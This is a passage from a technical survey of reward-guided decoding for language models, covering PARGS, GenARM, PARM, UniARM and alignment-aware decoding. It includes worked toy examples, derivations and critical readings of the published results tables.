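| Next token | Base probability | Prefix score | Result, $\beta = 0.5$ | Result, $\beta = 1.5$ | Result, $\beta = 2.5$ |
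|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.317 | 0.180 |
| whether | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.418 | 0.631 | 0.800 |
| my | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.115 | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| French | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $\beta = 1.5$, the sum for "whether" is $\log 0.30 + 1.5 \times 1.8 = 1.496$, and the sum for "how" is 0.807. The exponentials are 4.46 for "whether", 2.24 for "how" and 0.37 for "my". They total 7.07, so "whether" gets a probability of 0.631.

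The token "French" would get the highest score, 3.0, but the reward model never scores it because it is the fourth most probable token. With $k = 4$ and $\beta = 1.5$, it would be the most likely choice, with probability 0.389 against 0.386 for "whether". That would be an improvement if the score were right, and a mistake if the reward model just gave higher scores to summaries that mention the topic early. A small $k$ limits the damage from such errors but also excludes some good tokens.

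Rashid and colleagues varied both settings on the summarisation task in the 2025 revision of their paper. A separate reward model gave the guided summaries these average scores, with margins of 0.16 to 0.39:

| Value of $\beta$ | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 3.31 | 3.35 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 3.65 | 3.88 | 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 3.72 | 3.88 | 2.21 |
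| 2.5 | 2.20 | 2.65 | 2.88 |

They conclude that $\beta = 2.0$ is best for every $k$ and that the reward drops beyond it. This is roughly true for 5 and 10 candidates, but with 15 the best result came at 2.5, the largest value tested. It is also hard to see why five extra candidates should lower the reward by more than two points at $\beta = 1.0$, since the eleventh to fifteenth most probable tokens usually have little combined probability. Some of the pattern may be variation between runs that the margins do not capture.

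In a similar test in the 2024 version of the paper, the average reward rose from 1.27 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 2.90 at 2.5, then fell to 2.49 at 3.0. Average rewards differ a lot between experiments, even at the same $\beta$. At $\beta = 1.5$, the value listed for summarisation, they are 1.98 in the 2024 test, 3.88 in the 2025 test with $k = 10$, and 2.36 in the main comparison. The test prompts or the evaluating model probably changed, so only comparisons within one experiment are very informative. Both tests suggest that the best $\beta$ has to be found by trying different values.

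### A ratio of two optima

Theorem 3 of Rashid and colleagues relates the token-level policy to the distributions that RLHF aims at. Imagine that responses consisted of exactly $i$ tokens and that the prefix score were their reward. The KL-regularised optimum for this problem would be

$$\pi^*_i(y^{1:i} \mid x) = \frac{1}{C_i(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{1:i} \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i})},$$

where $C_i(x)$ makes the probabilities of all prefixes of length $i$ add up to 1. There is one such problem for every length. The theorem states that

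$$\pi(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi^*_i(y^{1:i} \mid x)}{\pi^*_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)}.$$

The proof starts from the token-level policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i})}$. Dividing by $e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i-1})}$ changes nothing after renormalisation, because all candidates for token $i$ follow the same prefix. The base policy's probability for the token is also the probability of the longer prefix divided by that of the shorter one. Together these steps give

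$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{1:i} \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i})}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i-1})}},$$

and the numerator and denominator are the two optima apart from the constants $C_i$ and $C_{i-1}$.

If both optima belonged to the same problem, this ratio would be an ordinary conditional probability. They do not. One can also get a probability for the shorter prefix from $\pi^*_i$, by adding up the probabilities of all its one-token extensions. The result is proportional to

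$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\, e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i-1}v)}.$$

This agrees with $\pi^*_{i-1}$ only if the sum equals $e^{\beta r(x,\,y^{1:i-1})}$ up to a factor that is the same for all prefixes of that length. Soft values satisfy this condition, but scores learned from inherited labels generally do not.

In the running example, the one-token and two-token problems have different optima. With uniformly drawn training pairs, the prefix score of $a$ is 0.222 below that of $b$, so at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy for the one-token problem chooses $a$ with probability 0.445. The two-token problem uses the rewards of the full responses, so it has the usual optimum, which starts with $a$ with probability 0.669.

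For the second token after a, the ratios in the theorem are 0.657/0.445 = 1.478 for token 1 and 0.012/0.445 = 0.027 for token 2. They add up to 1.505, so the program divides by that sum to get probabilities, which cancels the 0.445. In general, the denominator in Theorem 3 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. PARGS draws token $i$ as though it were the last token of a response from $\pi^*_i$, then uses a different policy, $\pi^*_{i+1}$, for the next token.

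Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that no single RLHF policy matches this procedure. They accept this mismatch partly because the exact next-token policy is intractable, whereas PARGS runs in linear time. They also argue that none of the optima for different lengths is necessarily better than the others, since each comes from considering prefixes of a different length.

The argument about compute is strong, but the claim that the optima for different lengths matter equally is not very convincing. Users read finished responses, and annotators judged them too, so the optimum for full-length responses matters more than the others. Rashid and colleagues also call the ratio policy a necessary trade-off for avoiding the undefined prefix scores of ARGS. But methods that predict the final reward also avoid undefined scores, and decoding with a model of the soft value would approximate the full-length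 optimum directly.

### The distribution over full responses

Sampling token by token produces each response with a probability equal to the product of its steps. Using the view of token $i$ as the last token of a length-$i$ problem, one can rearrange this product as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi^*_n(y \mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{n}\frac{\pi^*_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)}{\pi^*_i(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that a draw from the length-$i$ optimum begins with $y^{1:i-1}$. Each factor is therefore the ratio of the same prefix's probabilities under the optima of two neighbouring problems, and it equals 1 where they agree. The product reduces to the KL-regularised optimum only if the factors cancel for every response.

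For a1 in the running example, the formula gives 0.657 × 0.445/0.669 = 0.437. The calculation from the scores themselves shows where the loss comes from. Setting the score of b to zero, the probability of a1 is

$$\frac{0.25 \times e^{-0.222 + 2}}{0.900 \times 3.762} = 0.437.$$

The exponent contains the score of prefix a as well as the reward of a1. The denominator contains one normaliser per token, 0.900 for the first and 3.762 for the second after a. After b, the second normaliser is only 1.859. Prefix a has the larger normaliser because it leads to the best response, and dividing by it lowers the probability of a1. An exact prefix score would be high enough to compensate, but the learned score of a is too low. A response of $n$ tokens has $n$ scores and $n$ normalisers.

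| Response | Optimum | PARGS |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.657 | 0.437 |
| a2 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| b1 | 0.242 | 0.406 |
| b2 | 0.089 | 0.149 |

The average reward is 1.263, compared with 1.532 at the optimum and 1.330 when guidance ignores the first token. If the model were trained on the independently drawn pairs that make the prefix scores soft values, the same algorithm would return a1 with the exact probability of 0.657.

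In a long response, small disagreements could compound. If each factor were 1.01, 200 of them would make a response 7.3 times as probable as it should be. If the factors fell randomly above and below 1, most of the effect would cancel. Importance weights, which adjust for how often a sampler produces each response, can correct such distortions in principle.

The example also offers one explanation for the fall in reward at high $\beta$, which can occur even when every finished response has the right score. The average reward under PARGS is 1.263 at $\beta = 1$, rises to 1.317 at $\beta = 2$, and falls to 1.242 at $\beta = 5$. Stronger guidance improves the choice of the second token but makes the program more likely to start with b, the wrong first token. With very large $\beta$ it always writes b1 and gets a reward of 1. Under the exact policy, the average reward is 1.850 at $\beta = 2$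 and never falls as $\beta$ grows.

### Rewards in summarisation and dialogue

The main experiments measured the average reward of responses to 100 test prompts for each task. For summarisation, the base model was GPT2-large, fine-tuned on Reddit posts and their TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") summaries. For dialogue, it was Llama-2-7b with single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF. The prefix reward model for both tasks was DeBERTa-v3-large, while a different reward model, trained on full responses, did the scoring. Standard errors are in brackets:

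| Method | Summarisation | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no guidance | −0.11 (0.28) | −1.42 (0.21) |
| ARGS | 1.57 (0.21) | −0.97 (0.19) |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 (0.20) | −0.97 (0.18) |
| PARGS | 2.36 (0.20) | −0.88 (0.19) |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 (0.19) | 0.17 (0.18) |
| DPO | 0.81 (0.26) | −0.79 (0.31) |
| PPO | 2.41 (0.23) | not reported |

In summarisation, PARGS improved on unguided sampling by about as much as PPO did, without changing the base model. Greedy PARGS and greedy ARGS both always pick the candidate with the highest sum, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of training on prefixes. Greedy PARGS scored 0.49 higher in summarisation, which is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference if the samples are independent. In dialogue, the two scored the same, and best-of-10 beat PARGS by more than a point.

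The DPO figure for summarisation is surprisingly low, given that Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on this kind of task. Rashid and colleagues trained their DPO models for only one pass through the data and adjusted only small added matrices. Training for longer and adjusting all the weights might have closed much of the gap.

The 2025 revision adds controlled decoding as a baseline and a third task, in which PARGS guided Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on instructions from UltraFeedback. The reward model for this task started from Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The revision also reports Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the differences in reward on individual prompts by size and check whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. A small p-value means that PARGS did significantly better, and a value close to 1 means that the evidence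 points the other way:

| PARGS compared with | Summarisation | UltraFeedback | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Controlled decoding | below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| ARGS | below 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.46 |
| Best-of-N | 0.008 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| DPO | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |

The advantage over ARGS is therefore clear in summarisation and absent in dialogue. On UltraFeedback it is borderline, because a p-value of 0.040 is weak evidence when fifteen tests were run. Best-of-N clearly did better on that dataset.

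Some of these p-values fit the averages poorly. Best-of-10 led by 1.05 points in dialogue, with standard errors below 0.2, which would normally give a p-value much closer to 1 than 0.89. In summarisation it trailed by only 0.16 points, yet the p-value is 0.008. A test on individual prompts can detect smaller differences than a comparison of averages, but mismatches in both directions are a reason to treat the exact values with caution.

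### Who grades the output

Using a separate reward model to score the text avoids the most obvious problem with the ARGS experiments, where one model both steered and scored it. But two reward models can still share errors. For example, both may have learned from the same annotators to score confident or detailed answers highly, regardless of accuracy.

A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the guiding model's score is the sum of true quality, an error shared with the evaluator, and a private error. The three terms are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Selecting text whose guiding score is 2 points above average then raises quality by 1 point on average and each error by 0.5. The evaluator's score doesn't include the private error, so it rises by 1.5 points on average, a third of which comes from the shared error.

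Rashid and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare responses. It rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 10, with the order shuffled because language models tend to favour a response for its position. The results are percentages:

| Task | Opponent | PARGS won | Tied | PARGS lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ARGS | 73 | 0 | 27 |
| Summarisation | Best-of-10 | 55 | 0 | 45 |
| Summarisation | DPO | 59 | 1 | 40 |
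| Summarisation | PPO | 56 | 0 | 44 |
| Dialogue | Top-k sampling | 56 | 15 | 29 |
| Dialogue | ARGS | 49 | 11 | 40 |
| Dialogue | Best-of-10 | 36 | 11 | 53 |
| Dialogue | DPO | 27 | 14 | 59 |

If GPT-4 judged the same 100 prompts, PARGS's win over ARGS in summarisation is unlikely to be chance, but its leads over best-of-10 and PPO could easily be. In dialogue, PARGS clearly beat unguided sampling and clearly lost to DPO, and its small lead over ARGS could also be chance.

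GPT-4's judgements differed most from the reward scores for DPO. In summarisation, DPO's reward was well below that of ARGS, but GPT-4 chose DPO over PARGS in 40% of comparisons and ARGS over PARGS in only 27%. In dialogue, DPO's reward was only 0.09 above that of PARGS, but GPT-4 chose DPO more than twice as often. The evaluating reward model therefore scored reward-guided methods more favourably than GPT-4 did in both tasks. Errors shared by the evaluating and guiding reward models would produce this pattern, but GPT-4 also has biases, so the comparison cannot show which judge was closer to human opinion.

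Human judgements are scarce. For the 2025 revision, six people scored responses to UltraFeedback prompts for instruction following, correctness and helpfulness, without knowing which method had produced them. The published percentages come from 20 evaluations, which would make the counts against each opponent:

| Opponent | PARGS won | Tied | PARGS lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Controlled decoding | 10 | 4 | 6 |
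| DPO | 12 | 5 | 3 |

With ties excluded, chance alone would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one against ARGS about 2% of the time. The figure is 4% for DPO and 45% for controlled decoding. The results are encouraging for such a small test, but the test did not include best-of-N, the baseline with the highest reward on this dataset.

A published sample suggests that evaluators may have been rewarding fuller answers even when the details were invented. The prompt was a question about how the Monkey King, the hero of the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, fought a vampire. The DPO model replied in one sentence that he fought a vampire in that novel, which hardly answers the question. PARGS produced a fuller story about a demon leader named Yin Yang Shou and his magical sword, both of which it seems to have invented. The story is more satisfying to read, and a judge who does not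 check the facts could easily score it higher.

PARGS's dialogue responses were on average at least as varied as those from unguided top-k sampling, although strong guidance could make responses more alike by concentrating probability on a few tokens. Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and measured how much they overlapped using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The average overlap was 0.188 for PARGS, 0.195 for top-k sampling and 0.207 for DPO. The differences are small and were published without error margins. In summarisation, overlap fell from about 0.30 with 5 candidates to about 0.25 with 15, and $\beta$ made little difference.

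*Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026) reports a less favourable result from applying PARGS to grammatical error correction, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the base model. Under a reward model trained on human preferences between corrections, PARGS scored an average of 2.96 (standard error 0.18), ARGS 2.98 and the unguided model 3.02. The differences between these three were not significant. FaRMA, a newer method that Rashid and colleagues compared with PARGS in 2025, scored 3.53. GPT-5 preferred FaRMA's corrections to PARGS's in 63% of comparisons and to the unguided model's in 64%, so this result also gives no sign that PARGS helped. The guidance may have been too weak, since $\beta$ was 0.5, a value at which PARGS also did poorly in summarisation.

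### The cost of each token

With $k = 10$, generating each token takes one call to the base policy and ten calls to the reward model. Rashid and colleagues estimate the computation from model size, because processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Excluding the parameters that represent individual vocabulary items, the reward model, DeBERTa-v3-large, has about 0.30 billion parameters, while the base models, GPT2-large and Llama-2-7b, have about 0.71 billion and 6.4 billion. Ten reward calls therefore add 4.3 times the base model's computation with GPT2-large and 0.47 times with Llama-2-7b, whereas best-of-10 always adds nine times. On this estimate, PARGS needs about half as much computation as best-of-10 with GPT2-large and about one-seventh as much with Llama-2-7b.

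The estimate treats each reward call as processing only one new token. That would be right for a unidirectional scorer like the one Deng and Raffel chose, but DeBERTa has to reprocess the prompt and the whole prefix for every candidate.

For a post of 300 tokens and a summary of 40, this amounts to about 128,000 tokens of reward-model computation. Best-of-10 needs 3,400, because it scores each finished summary once. Including the base model's share, PARGS with GPT2-large and DeBERTa would take roughly 25 times as much computation as best-of-10. The difference in waiting time would be smaller, because a GPU can process the tokens of a text in parallel. A one-directional reward model would avoid most of this extra work, although it would still process each of the $k$ candidates at every position.

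## Reward models written as next-token probabilities

PARGS calls its reward model once for every candidate token and trains it on labels that are often wrong near the start of a response. A language model, by contrast, gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary in a single call. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a second language model as the reward model, with its log-probabilities as the rewards, and calls it an autoregressive reward model.

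### How GenARM trains and decodes

Write $\pi_r$ for the second language model. The reward of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_r(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}).$$

Training puts this sum into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on finished responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log\sigma\Big(\beta_r \log\pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log\pi_r(y_l \mid x)\Big).$$

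The constant $\beta_r$ sets the scale. The loss compares only complete responses, so no prefix needs a label, but the total still splits into one term per token. Those terms guide decoding:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})\;\pi_r(v \mid x, y^{1:i-1})^{\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the program multiplies two probabilities. If the base policy gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.2 and the reward model gives them 0.1 and 0.5, the products are 0.06 and 0.10, so the second token becomes more likely.

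Each decoding step takes one call to each model, however many candidate tokens there are. FaRMA and the scorers of Mudgal and colleagues also rate the whole vocabulary in one call. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter base model and reward model, GenARM took 7.28 seconds to write 128 tokens and ARGS took 7.74. ARGS was only slightly slower even though it scored ten candidates per token, presumably because the GPU processed them in parallel.

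The two constants together determine the strength of the guidance. If the fit is perfect, $\log\pi_r$ equals the annotators' reward divided by $\beta_r$, plus a constant for each prompt. In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used $\beta_r = 0.05$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives a nominal strength of 20 on the scale of the Bradley-Terry rewards. The calculations below set both constants to 1.

### What a token's score means

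A perfectly fitted reward model gives each response a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward. In the running example, responses beginning with "a" account for 66.9% of the total exponentiated reward, so $\pi_r$ gives "a" a probability of 0.669 as the first token. A token's score after a given prefix is the logarithm of a fraction: the exponentiated reward of all responses that begin with the prefix and that token, divided by the exponentiated reward of all responses that begin with the prefix.

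With the uniform base policy, this share equals the exact next-token probability. The base policy gives both first tokens probability 1/2, so multiplying by it doesn't change their relative probabilities, and GenARM starts 66.9% of responses with "a", as it should. PARGS, with uniformly drawn pairs, did so in 44.5%. GenARM's perfect fit doesn't depend on how the dataset pairs the responses, as long as annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data connect all the responses.

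In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is the value after taking it minus the value before. Xu and colleagues interpret $\log\pi_r$, the token's score, as an advantage under the regret preference model, which assumes that people prefer the response whose choices came closer to the best ones available. The values include both the reward and a bonus for keeping the policy's choices random. The token's score therefore reflects both its immediate effect and what it makes possible later.

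*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the regret model and the Bradley-Terry model are equivalent for text if the reward of a response is the sum of its token rewards, so this reading does not require a new theory of annotators. Without discounting, the advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the value of the prompt, which cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

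The result holds for the advantages of any policy, so preferences between finished responses cannot determine which policy's advantages a model has learned. That depends on the form of the reward model. GenARM's scores are log probabilities, so their exponentials must add up to 1, which gives every possible continuation equal weight in the value of a prefix. A real base policy gives almost all strings of tokens a negligible probability, so its soft values can be very different.

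### The log-ratio in DPO

DPO defines the reward relative to the base policy. *From r to Q* interprets this reward at the token level, where a token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under the base policy.

A short calculation shows why the ratios are useful for prefixes. For any prefix $u$,

$$\sum_c \pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x,u)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(uc \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(uc \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x)}.$$

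In DPO, the ratio for a full response equals $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the trained model's implied reward, so the left-hand side is the average that defines the soft value. The soft value of $u$ is the sum of the log-ratios up to the end of $u$, divided by $\beta$. The log-ratio for a single token, divided by $\beta$, is the change in soft value from adding that token.

ImplicitPRM uses this running total as its prefix score, which may help explain why it predicted preferences well partway through a response. The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it guarantees only that the prefix scores agree with the model's final scores. Training determines whether those final scores match people's preferences.

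Multiplying the base policy by DPO's ratio returns $\pi_\theta$ itself, so the ratio is useful for guidance only with a different base model or strength. GenARM trains without a reference model, which Xu and colleagues present as an advantage because one reward model can guide many base models. Training this way also leaves the reward model without information about what a particular base model is likely to generate next.

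Zeng and colleagues interpret the log-ratio differently. Like Mudgal and colleagues, they start from the choice of a single token, so the optimal ratio reflects the average final reward if the base policy writes the rest of the response. The advantage under the base policy is then the sum of the log-ratio and a KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, divided by $\beta$. The meaning of the ratio therefore depends on which problem we assume the trained policy solves.

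### What the expressiveness theorem covers

Xu and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They state in Theorem 3 that every equivalence class of rewards can be represented as $\log\pi_r(y \mid x)$ for some probability distribution $\pi_r(y \mid x)$.

The proof subtracts $\log\sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from the reward, where $z$ runs over all responses. This turns the exponentiated rewards into probabilities without changing any preference. In the running example, it subtracts 2.420 from every reward, giving −0.420, −4.420, −1.420 and −2.420, which are the logarithms of 0.657, 0.012, 0.242 and 0.089. According to the paper's appendix, each class contains only one such distribution.

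In principle, that uniqueness answers Rashid and colleagues' objection to full-response reward models. The running example has six unknown next-token probabilities. They must add up to 1 after the empty prefix, after a and after b, which gives three equations. The four responses supply three independent reward differences, which give three more. Together, the six equations determine the six probabilities, so the prefix scores are no longer arbitrary.

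However, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable distribution exists, not that training will find it. Suppose the data compare only a1 with b2, and annotators choose a1 in 88.1% of cases. The loss is then lowest when $\pi_r$ makes a1 7.39 times as probable as b2, and many models satisfy this. One could give token a a probability of 0.881 and treat the second tokens as equally likely. Another could treat the first tokens as equally likely, then give token 1 a probability of 0.9 after a and token 2 a probability of 0.122 after b. The two models have the same loss, but only the first favors a over b as the first token.

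With real preference data, the token scores therefore still depend on generalisation from other prompts.

The decoding rule also differs from the theorem. The paper's distribution for full responses has a single normaliser, $Z(x)$, but the decoding rule normalises at every token, and the two procedures agree only in special cases. Xu and colleagues justify normalising at every token by its resemblance to earlier methods that combine several language models.

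This calculation, which is not in the paper, changes the base policy of the running example so that it writes 1 after a with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The rewards and the other base probabilities stay the same. The soft value of a falls from 1.325 to −0.150, and the exact probability of starting with a falls from 0.669 to 0.316. GenARM still gives 0.669, because its reward model does not use the base policy and both first tokens remain equally probable under that policy.

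| Response | New base policy | Optimum | GenARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.050 | 0.272 | 0.575 |
| a2 | 0.450 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| b1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.242 |
| b2 | 0.250 | 0.184 | 0.089 |

GenARM gives the second token the right probabilities given the first, but its probabilities for the first token are wrong because they leave out the second token's normaliser. This normaliser is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\pi_r(v)$ over the two possible next tokens. It is 0.114 after *a* and 0.5 after *b*. The value after *a* is lower because the base policy and the reward model assign high probability to different next tokens. An exact policy would multiply each first token's weight by the corresponding normaliser, giving *a* a probability of 0.316. GenARM instead divides by the normaliser when it reaches the second token, after the first has already been chosen.

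In this example, GenARM has a higher average reward than the optimum (1.201 versus 0.953), but it also diverges further from the base policy (1.155 versus 0.646), so its net value is lower (0.046 versus 0.307). The exact policy with stronger guidance could reach an average reward of about 1.35 at the same divergence as GenARM.

Changing the guidance strength can also cause errors. With the original uniform base policy and $\beta = 2$, the exact probability of starting with a is 0.867, while GenARM gives 0.804. In practice, the errors should be smaller when the base policy and the reward model give similar probabilities to most continuations. They are likely to be larger when the reward model favours openings that the base policy cannot easily complete, such as the start of a difficult proof.

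### GenARM's experiments

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model and a DPO baseline from the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model on HH-RLHF, then had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 test prompts. Two of the other baselines use a full-response reward model to choose among longer pieces of text. Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidate tokens by 20 further tokens before scoring it, and CARDS generates and selects short segments. The results for GenARM are percentages:

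| Opponent | GenARM won | Tied | GenARM lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3 | 8.2 | 26.4 |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2 | 5.9 | 27.9 |
| CARDS | 54.7 | 5.2 | 40.1 |
| DPO | 48.0 | 6.9 | 45.1 |

GenARM's leads over the first three are convincing, but GenARM and DPO can't be distinguished at this sample size. GenARM was also much faster than Transfer-Q and CARDS, which took 131 and 87 seconds for 128 tokens. But all three decoding baselines apply a full-response reward model to unfinished text. The experiment doesn't compare GenARM with a model trained to score prefixes, such as those of Mudgal and colleagues or Rashid and colleagues.

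Some of the gain could also come from sharpening the base policy's distribution rather than from learned preferences. The reward model and the base policy started from the same fine-tuned model. If training had changed nothing, multiplying their probabilities at $\beta = 1$ would square the base policy's probabilities, which is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The baselines do not include a run with an untrained reward model, which would have measured this effect.

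In a second set of experiments, Xu and colleagues tested whether a small reward model can guide a larger base model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and used it to guide Tulu2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The DPO baseline had to be trained separately at each size.

GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70% of DPO's improvement over the original model, with the unguided 7-billion-parameter model's responses as the baseline for judging. With GPT-4's responses as the baseline, it achieved about half of DPO's improvement in raw win rate and over 60% in length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. The reward model adds roughly 10% to the computation of the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas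 best-of-16 requires sixteen responses from that model.

Best-of-16 beat GenARM on the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4, but lost on the raw win rate and in direct comparisons with GenARM. Xu and colleagues attribute the length-controlled result to Best-of-16's short responses, which the length correction favours when the opponent writes long ones. That is plausible, but it means the ranking depends on how one corrects for length. ARGS had difficulty with the long answers in this test and produced gibberish at its usual weight of 1.5, so Xu and colleagues lowered the weight to 0.4.

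### Several objectives in one reward model

Users may want different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM can train one reward model for each objective and multiply their probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects the objective's importance. In tests on Alpaca-7B, this gave a better trade-off than averaging the weights of separately trained DPO models and did about as well as reinforcement learning with a new training run for each balance.

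This approach needs more computation as the number of objectives grows, and reward models trained separately may conflict. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore train a single reward model that takes the desired balance between objectives as an input. The balance controls a small matrix inside the low-rank adjustments to the network's weights. Each training step draws a random balance and minimises the sum of the objectives' Bradley-Terry losses, weighted by that balance, so users can later choose any balance without retraining.

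Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM's separate components for each objective can interfere with one another. Their model computes one set of features for all objectives, then rescales and shifts them according to the balance between objectives. They also add a loss for the overall preference at that balance.

Both papers report two measures. Hypervolume is the size of the region of reward combinations that the results match or beat, so it rises when a method offers better trade-offs. The mean inner product is the average of the rewards weighted by the requested balance. In the table, hypervolume comes first. The 2025 rows are from Lin and colleagues and the 2026 rows from Xie and colleagues:

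| Year | Objectives | Reward model and base model | GenARM | PARM | UniARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 7B guiding 7B | 99.3 / 0.80 | 113.4 / 2.59 | – |
| 2025 | 2 | 7B guiding 65B | 114.8 / 1.81 | 121.7 / 3.46 | – |
| 2025 | 3 | 1.1B guiding 7B | 44.4 / 0.93 | 82.1 / 1.42 | – |
| 2026 | 2 | 7B guiding 7B | 97.7 / 1.78 | 109.0 / 2.75 | 129.2 / 3.58 |
| 2026 | 2 | 7B guiding 65B | 111.7 / 1.99 | 120.9 / 3.52 | 131.8 / 3.76 |
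| 2026 | 3 | 7B guiding 13B | 97.4 / 1.07 | 119.2 / 1.21 | 125.6 / 1.34 |

PARM improved on GenARM in every test, and UniARM improved on PARM. The sizes of the gains are less certain. GenARM's mean inner product on the 7B safety task was 0.80 in one paper and 1.78 in the other, a larger difference than UniARM's lead of 0.83 over PARM. The papers used different limits on response length, which may explain some of the difference. In the UniARM experiments, open-source reward models labelled the training pairs and apparently also scored the output, so the same errors could affect both the labels and the scores.

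Using fewer reward models also saves less time than one might expect. With three objectives, PARM reduced the time to generate 512 tokens only from 48.4 to 39.0 seconds, because the base model still had to run at every step. In the 2026 test with a larger reward model, PARM and UniARM both took 8.7 seconds for 128 tokens, compared with 18.6 for GenARM.

### Guiding models that describe images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often mention objects that are not there. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies GenARM's loss and decoding rule to this problem. The abstract describes the guidance as a ratio between two models, but the equations multiply the base model's probabilities by the reward model's, as in GenARM.

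The base model generates the preference data without human annotators. It describes several altered versions of an image, then merges the descriptions into one answer. The merged answer is labeled as preferred over the model's ordinary answer. GPT-4o agreed with that ranking in 97.3% of pairs from one dataset and 85.1% from another.

When a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters guided LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 48.8% to 20.3%. LLaVA's score on POPE, which tests whether a model correctly identifies the objects present in an image, rose from 85.9 to 91.7. SeVa, a method that fine-tunes the base model, reduced the share of faulty descriptions almost as much, to 20.5%, but reached only 86.7 on POPE.

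The method also worked on newer models. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of faulty descriptions fell from 37.1% to 10.5%, while the time per response rose from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds. LLaVA-1.5-7B performed best on a general test when the exponent on the reward model's probabilities was 0.6, and worse when it was larger.

### Decoding with the ratio from DPO

Developers who have already trained a model with DPO can use its log-ratio without further training. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) observe that even a perfect DPO model's probabilities depend partly on the base policy's. In the modified running example, b1 is more probable than a1 at the optimum, even though b1 has a lower reward, because the base policy rarely writes a1.

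Alignment-aware decoding runs both the DPO model and the model it was trained from. At each step, it keeps the tokens that are at least one-tenth as probable as the DPO model's most probable token, then picks the one with the highest ratio of its probability under the DPO model to its probability under the starting model. The filter is necessary because a tiny change in the probability of a rare token can produce a very large ratio.

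This method aims for a high reward instead of the KL-regularised optimum, but it does not always find the response with the highest reward. In the modified example, the exact ratio is 0.63 for a and 1.37 for b, so the program starts with b, writes b1 and misses the better response, a1. The ratio measures the change in soft value, which still depends on what the base policy tends to write.

Berdoz and colleagues tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on six preference datasets. Alignment-aware decoding had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, it scored 2.22, compared with 0.98 for greedy decoding from the DPO model and 1.06 for best-of-2. Emulated fine-tuning, which multiplies the original model's probabilities by a power of the same ratio, scored 1.27.

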